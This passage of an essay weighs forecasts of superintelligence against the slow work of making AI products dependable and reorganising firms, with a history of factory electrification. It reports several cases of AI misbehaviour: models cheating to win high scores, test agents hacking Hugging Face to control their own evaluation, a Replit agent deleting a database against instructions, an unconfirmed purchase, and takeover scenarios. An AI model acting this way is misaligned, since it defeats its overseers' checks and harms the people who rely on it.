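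Aschenbrenner concedes that a millionfold increase in researchers wouldn't supply the computing power experiments need, so he claims only a tenfold speed-up. Even that is demanding. If AI made 70% of the research process instantaneous and left the other 30% unchanged, the whole process would run only about 3.3 times faster. To make it ten times faster, AI would have to eliminate 90% of the time, including time spent waiting for experiments to finish. Aschenbrenner thinks automated researchers could do this by running smaller experiments, choosing them better and making fewer mistakes. Colleagues at AI companies told him that good choices and bug-free code could cut the computing needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. His forecast depends heavily on this informed guess about what careful people could save. His friend James Bradbury raised a good objection when he asked why,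 if more researchers would speed things up so much, the tens of thousands in universities contribute so little to progress at the leading companies.

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to win the race to superintelligence, but he also warns that losing control of it could easily be catastrophic, so he isn't an accelerationist in Andreessen's sense. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also combines hope and fear. In March 2025 his company told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Amodei's definition of the term as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for weeks, and running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. The definition comes from "Machines of Loving Grace", his essay about how much good such a system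 could do. In 2026 he published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which Shapira, in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, lists as a call to slow down.

Other company leaders talk about self-improvement as a current project. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in October 2026 that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill". Two weeks later Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that he expected self-improvement to speed up the company's work further over the next twelve months, according to therandomarchivist in *2027*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028 at 60%, according to Shapira (2026) in *Eliezer Yudkowsky Post-Debate Reaction, Elon's New Frenemy*. But Brin was describing researchers and models working together on the next model, which is a much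 weaker claim than Aschenbrenner's because people are still part of the loop.

### The case for alarm

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that a modern AI may end up with goals nobody intended, because developers don't write its goals but train it until it behaves well enough. If it were far more capable than people, they argue, it would take the resources it needed for those goals and prevent anyone from interfering. Engineers normally learn from failures, but they could not learn from the first serious failure here because it would kill everyone.

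Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't depend on a date. They consider the outcome much easier to predict than the timing, just as it's easier to predict that a top chess program will beat an amateur than to predict its moves. A reader could therefore accept both their argument and a techno-realist's estimate of several decades. Their argument is weaker where it infers that goals nobody chose would lead to everyone's death, since an AI could have odd goals and still care about people.

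Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT and later led safety work at the US government's AI safety institute, relies more on observed behaviour. In lectures in November 2026, he argued that training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). When developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. This is evidence that current methods don't reliably give models the goals developers intend, but it doesn't show how often such a model would go as far as seizing power.

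### *AI 2027*, step by step

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) turns these worries into a dated story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. They published it in April 2025 and later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, though their median dates were somewhat later. The table shows who would have to adopt AI for each step in the story to happen.

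| Step | Date in the story | Who has to use the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Agents help with programming | 2025–2026 | Programmers, above all OpenBrain's own |
| AI programs better than any human | March 2027 | OpenBrain |
| AI does research better than any human | September 2027 | OpenBrain |
| Superintelligence | End of 2027 | OpenBrain |
| AI guides strategy and industry | From late 2027 | Government, armed forces, manufacturers |
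| AI kills most people, in one of two endings | 2030 | Nobody new |

AI 2027 describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose first useful agents speed up its progress in algorithms by about half. By March 2027 it runs 200,000 copies of a superhuman programmer, but progress is only about four times faster than with humans alone, because coding is just one part of research. The company still needs research taste, the judgement of which experiments are worth running. Its next system has this too, and progress reaches about fifty times the human rate despite a shortage of computing power. Each system helps to build its successor, and superintelligence follows within months.

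None of this requires an ordinary firm to reorganise. But OpenBrain needs someone to pay for its enormous data centres, so a collapse in sales or investor confidence could slow its progress. Slow adoption would then matter even to a company that used its best models only for its own research. However, investors can keep paying for years in the hope of later profits.

Once superintelligence exists, the story does depend on adoption, but only by a few powerful institutions. The US government fears losing to China, so it gives the AI influence over military planning and lets it direct the building of factories and robots. In the "race" ending, the AI waits until it no longer needs people and then kills them with biological weapons. In the other ending, the company stops in time and rebuilds its systems so that people can monitor them.

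### A disaster needn't wait for adoption

If *AI 2027* is right about the early steps, the danger arises while most of the economy still looks normal. A bank that takes ten years to redesign its lending around AI would not delay an automated researcher at OpenBrain. Trouble can start before a product has any customers, as happened on a small scale in July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and ended up controlling the computers that ran their own evaluation. Christiano thinks they followed almost the same path as a takeover attempt, except that they didn't treat humans as obstacles or aim to take over completely.

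Criminals also don't need to wait for ordinary firms to adopt AI, and a state that stole a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) wouldn't need to either.

Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, accepts much of what techno-realists say about adoption. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he puts a 50% chance on AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. He gives the "diffusion gap" between that point and AI actually doing half of those jobs a 25% chance of lasting less than three years and a 50% chance of lasting less than ten. Medians don't add exactly, but together these suggest a date in the 2040s, which is close to what techno-realists expect. He is much more worried than they are because he thinks the dangerous events could come before the gap closes.

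Slow diffusion is therefore a good argument against a predicted economic boom in 2029, but a weak one against a predicted disaster in a laboratory in 2028. Slow institutions can even make such a disaster worse, because the kind of committee review that delays a hospital's purchase would also delay a government's response. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that the world might have to make major decisions far faster than its institutions were designed to.

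Techno-realists reply that intelligence is different from power, which Narayanan and Kapoor define as the ability to change one's environment. An AI in a data centre has only the power that people grant it or leave unprotected. It can design a weapon, but someone has to make the parts. It also depends on electricity, replacement chips and repair crews, so an AI that killed everyone too early would soon stop running.

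Christiano answers that an AI could get what it needs through hacking, persuasion, robots and new weapons. Human workers could keep the power stations running without knowing they were helping it. But *AI 2027* partly supports the techno-realists, since its superintelligence spends more than two years building industry before it can do without people. The outside world would probably slow a takeover, but the delay would help only if people noticed the danger while they could still switch the system off. That depends on security and monitoring rather than on how slowly banks and hospitals adopt AI.

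### The forecasts of November 2026

Forecasters mean different things by "AGI" and "superintelligence", so their dates are comparable only alongside their definitions.

| Forecaster, November 2026 | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best humans without AI | Likely in 2027 |
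| AI Futures Project | Top-Expert-Dominating AI: better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence: much better than humans at almost everything | About one in three within a year |
| Ege Erdil | An intelligence explosion from better software alone | 10–20% within three years |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

The AI Futures Project and Christiano make these forecasts on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows development much.

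The AI Futures Project changed its mind abruptly. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's forecast dates had hardly moved. At the time, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the real world five months ahead of the group's 2025 story. Even under the group's most aggressive model, the chance of so large an effect by then had been less than 4%.

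To check the result, they extended the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line, which gave July or September 2027. Extrapolating from what AI company employees say about their own productivity gave mid-2028. Among runs of their full model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median was February 2027, but it moved later when they also required a slower pace in May 2026.

Several of the methods rely on the same recent speed-up, much of it measured at one company, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by any overall figure between 1.3 and 3. At the low end, with the same 80% share, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2. That would still matter, but it wouldn't justify so large a revision. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that dates should move earlier but kept the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%. He thought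 some people were overreacting to a report that mostly confirmed what AI companies had been saying for months.

Christiano gave his one-in-three estimate in an interview on 16 November, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He put the risk of an AI takeover within a year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and people would be no more able to stop them than one person is to stop the US army. In the lectures he called the risk over three years "high" and compared the fastest path to a coin flip, but stressed that no model or set of past cases can supply a number.

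In a lecture covered by BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), the board member gave mathematics as one of his reasons. He argued that AI produced more advances in mathematics in October 2026 than the previous decade had, and that machine learning is similar enough for the same thing to happen there. He granted that machine learning is messier and needs more computing power. These differences matter because a computer can check a proof in minutes, whereas learning whether a training method works at full scale may take weeks on thousands of chips.

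Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts this part of the argument. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on 27 November, he and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems with a fixed supply of chips and data find so many ways to use them better that progress keeps accelerating, perhaps fitting ten years of it into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence doesn't justify much confidence in this, while Kokotajlo considers it more likely than not within the same three years. Erdil still expects rapid progress. For 2027 he forecasts AI that can beat any game on Steam, the largest online store for computer games, and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. The two agreed that even Erdil's lower probability would justify far more preparation than anyone was making.

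Since Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024, the dispute has narrowed to how much faster research goes when AI does more of the work but the number of chips stays the same, which researchers can measure. If research speeds up several times over, as Kokotajlo expects, the techno-realist account of ordinary firms will be of little use for understanding the most dangerous years. If researchers still have to wait for experiments, Erdil's date is more plausible, and adoption in the wider economy will have more time to matter.

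### Who gains from each forecast?

Critics often accuse forecasters of making predictions that benefit them financially, and such interests are easy to find among accelerationists. Andreessen is a co-founder and general partner of a venture capital firm (Jones, 2023), which published his manifesto. Aschenbrenner launched an investment fund for artificial general intelligence alongside his essay, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. Company leaders who predict superintelligence are usually also raising money to build it.

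But betting on a forecast also gives the forecaster a reason to get it right. By the end of July 2026, heavy losses had shrunk Aschenbrenner's fund to $10 billion, according to reports collected by Shapira (2026) in *Anthropic's AI Went on a Hacking RAMPAGE, Leopold's Fund CRASH*. An investor can be right about a technology and still buy the wrong shares at the wrong time, so the losses don't refute his essay.

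Catastrophists depend on attention and donations. The AI Futures Project is funded entirely by gifts and grants, according to EA Crux Project's *AI Futures Project*, and an alarming forecast probably attracts more of them than a calm one. Liron Shapira, host of the programme Doom Debates, asked viewers for donations in the same episode that covered the July hacking incidents. But the AI Futures Project has also published dates that weakened its own headline forecast. By the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automation of coding had moved back to late 2029, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought it forward to mid-2028. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, yet he wants the companies to pause work on better algorithms, which would be unlikely to help OpenAI's sales.

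Techno-realists have interests too. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a sceptical book, *AI Snake Oil* (2024), and their reputation as writers and speakers depends partly on the view that the industry exaggerates. Their forecast also suits managers and ministers who would rather not act this year. Erdil, whose dates are the latest in the table, works for a company that would lose from a pause.

These interests help explain which arguments people publish and how forcefully, but not which argument is right, because people on every side have motives. It is more useful to ask what a forecaster stands to lose by being wrong. Aschenbrenner had his investors' money at stake, and the AI Futures Project's reputation is tied to 2027. Narayanan and Kapoor risk less because they avoid dates and probabilities.

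## What engineering problems separate a capable model from a dependable product?

A bank or a hospital can't reorganise around a model until someone has built a product its staff can depend on. Narayanan and Kapoor expect building such products to be slow. The most familiar reason is that models make mistakes, and a long job gives them many chances to make one.

### How small errors add up

An AI agent does a job in steps, such as opening a file, changing a line and running a test. If each step succeeds with probability p and any failure ruins the job, the chance of completing all n steps is pⁿ.

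| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If one wrong step ruins a job, an agent that gets 99% of its steps right will fail most 100-step jobs. Cutting its errors to a tenth lets it take ten times as many steps with the same chance of success, so a modest improvement in a model can suddenly make long jobs possible. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gave some support to this picture, finding that agents often had the skills for each step but struggled to string them together.

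The calculation is misleading when an agent can notice and repair its mistakes. If it makes an error in 1% of steps but fixes nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and a 100-step job succeeds about 90% of the time. Programming suits this kind of repair because failed tests reveal errors. An agent that misreads a clause in a contract gets no such signal, and an agent that sends a payment to the wrong person can't take it back.

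The formula also assumes that failures are independent, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows that they cluster on particular tasks. Among tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had had an independent 50% chance of success, the model would have succeeded in all six of METR's usual runs on fewer than 2% of tasks.

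### Why 70% can be enough, or useless

Two AI agents with the same accuracy may not be equally ready to work alone. Suppose two customer-service agents each resolve 70% of requests. The first handles every address change and simple refund but fails whenever a booking involves two airlines, so the company can send those bookings to its staff and leave the rest to the agent. The second fails with no pattern, so staff have to check everything it does.

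To measure this difference, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- consistency, or whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task
- robustness, or whether it copes with reworded requests, broken tools and changed data formats
- predictability, or whether its stated confidence tells the user when it will fail
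- safety, or how often it breaks rules and how much harm results

The team, which included Narayanan, tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that have to browse the web and handle files, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. They ran every task five times, tried five rewordings of each, deliberately made some tools fail, and asked the agents afterwards how confident they were.

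The consistency score is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is now the share of a task's runs that succeed. The first customer-service agent would score 1, the maximum, and the second would score 0.16.

Accuracy rose substantially over those two years, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents often failed at tasks they had previously completed. Most models handled broken tools well, but many could still do worse when a request was reworded without changing its meaning. Calibration clearly improved (a well-calibrated agent that claims 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time), but on GAIA the newer models were no better at identifying which of their own answers were wrong. The latest models broke far fewer rules, and their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

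The flat trend in consistency is weaker evidence against these models than it seems, because the formula also gives a perfect score to an agent that fails a task every time. A model that goes from never solving a problem to solving it half the time becomes more useful, but its consistency on that problem falls from 1 to 0. This may partly explain why Rabanser and colleagues found that small models were often as consistent as large ones, or more so. The two benchmarks also cover a narrow sample of work, and companies have since released stronger models. Still, a business that wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs the repeatable success that these models lacked.

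A product needs to be more reliable when nobody reviews its output before it takes effect. A programmer can reject an assistant's bad suggestion, which helped coding assistants spread while they were still unreliable. Without that check, mistakes take effect immediately. An agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent with 90% accuracy may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system if nobody can predict when it will fail. For comparison, the US aviation regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

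### Hours on a test, minutes at work

In November 2026, two sets of figures seemed to conflict on how much work an agent can do alone. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported METR's new time horizons, meaning the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete with 50% success. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025. The horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

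In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of agents. He calculated that agents succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, with the OpenAI figure adjusted upward for unclear requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. He also argued that the length of task agents could handle in real use was growing much more slowly than the benchmark estimates.

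The two measures differ in the success rate they require and the kind of work they cover. METR's headline figure requires success half the time, while Naam's requires it four times out of five. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions. Agents inside OpenAI work on the company's own research, where a request may be vague and much of the background is not written down. The people who set METR's human times were skilled but new to the task, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. An employee who already knows the project might be up to ten times faster, according to an estimate that Naam quotes.

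A rough calculation suggests that both sides can be right. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. METR finds its horizons by fitting a logistic curve that relates success to task length. Passing the same kind of curve through OpenAI's two points for each month, placed at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives these horizons:

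| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The time horizon inside OpenAI at 50% success is about a twelfth of METR's best figure but is growing almost as fast. The horizon at 80% success has barely changed. Agents are getting much better at long jobs they used to fail, but they still fail at too many short ones. Problems such as a missing permission or an ambiguous request can spoil a ten-minute job as easily as a ten-hour one.

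This supports Naam's main point, but any forecast from these data is fragile. OpenAI's 80% horizon has to grow 33-fold, or about five doublings, to reach the level that benchmarks already suggest. That would take 18 months at METR's pace and about eight years at the pace in the table. But if October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the eight-year estimate would shrink to about three years. The 80% figures also extrapolate from tasks of several hours down to tasks of minutes. And researchers may hand over harder jobs as agents improve, which would hide part of the progress.

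Neither measure is much use for judging near-perfect performance. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, points out that nobody has published horizons for 95% or 99% success. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks would distort the result. It expects the trend at higher success rates to resemble the ones it has measured. OpenAI's figures give some reason to doubt this for ordinary work.

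METR has started to test models on work that a computer can't easily score. Its staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too. But reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind recent gains in coding and mathematics, works best when a program can check an answer quickly.

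An agent's value also depends on more than its success rate. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 30% of their team's computing power and 40% of its staff. Experts who can quickly spot a bad result gain a lot even from a tool that fails half the time.

### The work around the model

In a test, someone has already given the agent the files it needs. At an insurance company, the same information may be spread over emails, scanned letters and a claims system from the 1980s that only accepts input through a clerk's screen. Engineers have to build a connection to each of these or let the agent operate the screen as a person would. They also have to ensure that the agent sees only the records that the employee using it is allowed to see.

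These connections need maintenance because companies move databases, rename fields and replace software. Rabanser and colleagues recommend retesting agents over time for this reason. Their agents handled most of the data format changes they tested well, so this part of integration is getting easier. Coding agents can also write some of the connecting software. At OpenAI, though, they completed only 43% of tasks in building research infrastructure, compared with 69% of communication tasks, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

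Missing context is harder to fix than missing data. An experienced claims handler knows which repair shops inflate their bills and which rule everyone ignores. A model can read a long manual in seconds, but somebody has to write down what the manual leaves out. Automatic scoring misses these unwritten standards, and METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged the whole result instead of scoring it automatically.

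Security conflicts with usefulness. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, so an attacker can hide a command in an email or web page and hope that the agent obeys it, which engineers call prompt injection. Developers train models to resist these attacks, but a company with secrets to protect also has to limit what the agent can read, send and delete. Blocking an agent from sending email prevents it from leaking a customer list that way, but also prevents it from replying to customers. Standard tests reveal little about this problem. Rabanser and colleagues left deliberate attacks out of their study, and Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks rarely punish mistakes.

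Then someone has to check the work. Let H be the cost of having a person do a job, A the cost of running the agent, C the cost of checking its output and p its success rate. If the checker catches every failure and a person then redoes the job from scratch, the average cost with AI is:

A + C + (1 − p)H

The company saves money only if A + C, the cost of running the agent and checking its work, is less than pH, the agent's accuracy times the cost of having a person do the job. Suppose an agent with 70% accuracy and a negligible running cost does a job that would take a person an hour. If checking takes 15 minutes, the average job needs 33 minutes of human time, including time to redo the failures. If checking takes 45 minutes, it needs 63, and the company would do better without the agent. Whether an agent saves money can therefore depend on how easy its results are to inspect.

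Mistakes that the checker misses add to the cost. If the agent fails 30% of the time, the checker misses a tenth of those failures, and each one costs $10,000, the expected loss is $300 per job. That is enough to rule out many uses, regardless of who is legally liable. If the agent fails only 1% of the time, the loss falls to $10. TechRadar reports that work by OpenAI's agents can look finished but contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

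Checking an agent's work takes less effort if a computer can do it, as with a mathematical proof, or if the agent can flag its doubtful answers. The GAIA results show little progress on flagging. A second model can review the first one's work, but this helps less when both tend to make the same mistakes. In fields without automatic tests, progress on checking is slower than on any other part of the problem except supplying unwritten knowledge.

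### When is automation worth paying for?

Before general-purpose models, the cost of building a system often determined whether a task was automated. In *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), Maja Svanberg and colleagues at MIT and IBM asked which visual tasks American firms could profitably automate with computer vision. Their example was a small bakery whose five bakers spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. A camera system could save at most about $14,000 a year in wages, far less than it would cost to develop and maintain. Across the economy, they found that only 23% of the wages paid for visual tasks went to work that was worth automating at the prices of the time.

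A bakery can now send a photograph to a general model for a fraction of a cent instead of training its own system. The cost barrier that Svanberg and colleagues measured is therefore much lower for jobs that a general model already does well enough, but it remains where a firm needs special cameras, local data or guaranteed accuracy.

The price of using existing capability is easing faster than any other constraint. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about $0.30 per question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for $0.0004 per question. Prices fall fastest when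 a level of performance is new, at 66% a quarter. Two years later, they fall at about half that rate.

How fast prices fall depends on the benchmark. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about threefold a year on one mathematics test to a thousandfold a year for some levels of performance. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* notes that companies may also tune cheap models to do well on famous tests, which would exaggerate the decline. Even a threefold yearly fall would be fast compared with most technologies.

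But the price of a fixed score isn't what users end up paying, because they tend to move to newer models and give them longer jobs. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October, 62% more than in September, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000. A cheaper model also doesn't reduce the cost of checking its output. If a job costs $10 to run and $30 to check, a 13-fold cut in the model's price lowers the total only from $40 to about $31. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* observes that rapidly falling prices can even delay adoption, since a buyer who expects a better and cheaper service in a few months has a reason to wait.

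On difficult work, agents can also cost more than people. In July 2026 METR proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget. METR tried the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that human contributors spent about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each 1% gain in speed, much of it on ideas that didn't work. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run. Their horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster.

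This was one contest, and the models started from a version that volunteers had already improved dozens of times. An analysis published by Redwood Research is more favourable to the agents. It counted only tasks that an AI completed for less than a set share of what a human would cost, and time horizons still doubled about every three months. Its author warns that agents may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of any given length. Both findings can be true if agents are good value on tasks with a known kind of solution and poor value on tasks where most of the money goes on failed ideas.

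Hardware is the constraint that companies can't quickly remove by spending more. Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in mid-November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Each AI chip also needs fast memory, which only a few companies make, and a new memory or chip factory takes years to build. A data centre needs a large, steady supply of electricity, and connecting one to the grid can take longer than building it.

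These shortages affect new and heavy uses more than simple ones. The price of a given level of performance has been falling rapidly because newer models get more work out of each chip, which suggests that the shortages are not holding back everyone. A clinic that wants to summarise letters is unlikely to notice them, but a company that wants to run thousands of agents on the newest model all day has to compete for chips, memory and power with the laboratories training its successor.

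## Why do organisations take years to change how they work?

A firm can buy a dependable AI product and all the computing it needs, yet gain little because the work around the product stays the same. Economists usually illustrate this with the electrification of American factories. The first power stations opened in the early 1880s, but manufacturers got little extra output from electricity until the 1920s.

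The standard account is the economic historian Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). At the time, economists were puzzled that computers had spread without raising productivity. Robert Solow had joked that you could see them everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David replied that someone in 1900 could have said the same about the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity.

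### From one big motor to many small ones

In a steam-powered factory, the engine turned long shafts that hung from the ceiling. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains that every shaft turned from morning to night, even when few machines were in use, and that one breakdown could stop the whole factory.

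The first factory owners to electrify usually replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. In some textile mills, one motor drove more than a thousand looms. This changed the source of power but not how anyone worked, and it saved little money. Driving the machinery accounted for less than a tenth of production costs, probably nearer a twentieth, so even free power would have made the goods only slightly cheaper. In 1891 large plants could still run their machines more cheaply on steam.

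During the 1890s some factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. This typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, mostly because owners could stop one workshop while another kept running. But fuel was at most about 3% of production costs, so the saving was less than 1% of those costs. The indirect benefits seem to have mattered at least as much. Owners could group related machines in specialised workshops, which often raised output and quality, and a breakdown no longer stopped the whole factory.

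The large gains came from putting a separate motor on every machine. Engineers could then arrange the machines in the order the work required, and cranes could move heavy parts through the space the shafts had filled. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, add that factories could now spread over a single storey with lighter walls, and alter one department without shutting down the rest. In 1901 an engineering professor, F. B. Crocker, summarised manufacturers' reports that output had often risen by 20 to 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers. Manufacturers who reported to engineering societies were probably more enthusiastic than most. Still, the superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power.

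Devine's figures show how long the gains took to arrive. In the last two columns, 1899 equals 100.

| Year | Electric share of power for driving machinery | Output per hour of work | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

By 1919 electric motors supplied more than half of factory power, but output per hour had risen only 28% in twenty years. It rose 72% in the next ten, so most of the benefit came after motors were already widespread. Output per unit of capital fell until 1919, partly because many factories bought motors but kept their old shafting. That fall began before 1899, so electricity can't have caused all of it.

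David and Wright attribute much of the delay to owners who had no good reason to scrap steam-powered plants that still worked. Cheap power from utilities also became widely available only after about 1914. Toolmakers had to redesign their machines, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted 30% of their range to individual motors. Architects and electrical engineers had to learn the new kind of factory one building at a time, according to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an unsigned online summary of David's paper.

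According to the summary, David could link only about half of the acceleration in productivity growth in the 1920s to electric motors. David and Wright also point to the end of mass immigration from Europe, which made labour scarce. After 1920 real industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier, and employers hired more selectively and kept workers longer. Investment was also high, and a firm that was building a new factory anyway could design it around motors. A labour shortage or an investment boom could likewise change when AI raises productivity by years, whatever the models can do.

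### Why one fast step isn't enough

The first electric motors disappointed because they improved a small part of the production process. The same arithmetic applies to a single office job. If AI makes a share s of the job k times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If AI makes one third of a job ten times faster, the whole job becomes about 1.4 times faster, or 1 / (2/3 + 1/30). Even if that third took no time, the job would be only 1.5 times faster.

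Suppose an insurance claim takes an hour of work. An employee spends 20 minutes reading the documents and 20 minutes getting missing information from the customer, and a supervisor spends 20 minutes checking the decision. If AI cuts the reading to two minutes, the claim takes 42. A far better model could save only those last two minutes of reading. But the insurer could also have the AI check the documents for missing information while the customer is still filling in the form, and send the supervisor only the doubtful claims. If getting information and checking decisions then took an average of five minutes each per claim, the total would fall to 12 minutes. Most of the saving would come from the reorganisation, which the web team and the supervisors would have to agree on first.

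If a claim spends nine days in queues, customers might not notice the smaller improvement, which saves only 18 minutes of reading. Faster reading may just lengthen the supervisor's queue.

### Does software need a new factory?

The strongest reason to doubt the comparison with electricity is that a firm can rent an AI model by the month and run it on computers and networks it already has. A mill owner had to buy motors, wait for power lines and often put up a new building. If worn-out buildings and missing power lines explain most of the forty-year delay, AI should bring benefits much sooner. AI might also help to design the new procedures, which electric motors could not do.

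According to the summary of his paper, David noted that a firm's data and procedures don't wear out as buildings do, which could make the shift to computers slower than the shift to electricity. A mill owner eventually had to rebuild, and could choose the new design then. An insurer can keep using claim categories from the 1980s for as long as someone maintains the system, so it may never have to start again. David also thought it was harder to fit computers to people than it had been to wire up lights and motors. Systems that take instructions in ordinary language have since made that much less of a problem.

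The factory case is therefore a better guide to what has to change than to how long the change will take. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), a framework for estimating what AI is worth to a company, assumes that most costs fall in the first 12 to 18 months and that the benefits build up over 24 to 42 months. These assumptions are plausible for one company that has decided to reorganise. The economy as a whole takes longer because companies start at different times and some have to try twice.

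### Worse before it gets better

Reorganising takes people away from their normal work, and a firm's accounts show the cost long before the benefit. In 2021 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this pattern the productivity J-curve. Retraining staff, cleaning up data and writing better procedures are investments that complement a new technology and pay off for years, but accountants record most of this spending as an ordinary expense. Measured productivity dips while the firm makes these investments and rises once it starts to use them.

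Suppose a firm has 100 employees who sell $10 million of services a year. For two years, ten of them reorganise the firm's data and rewrite its procedures instead of serving customers. In the third year they return to their old jobs, and the new procedures raise everyone's output by 15%.

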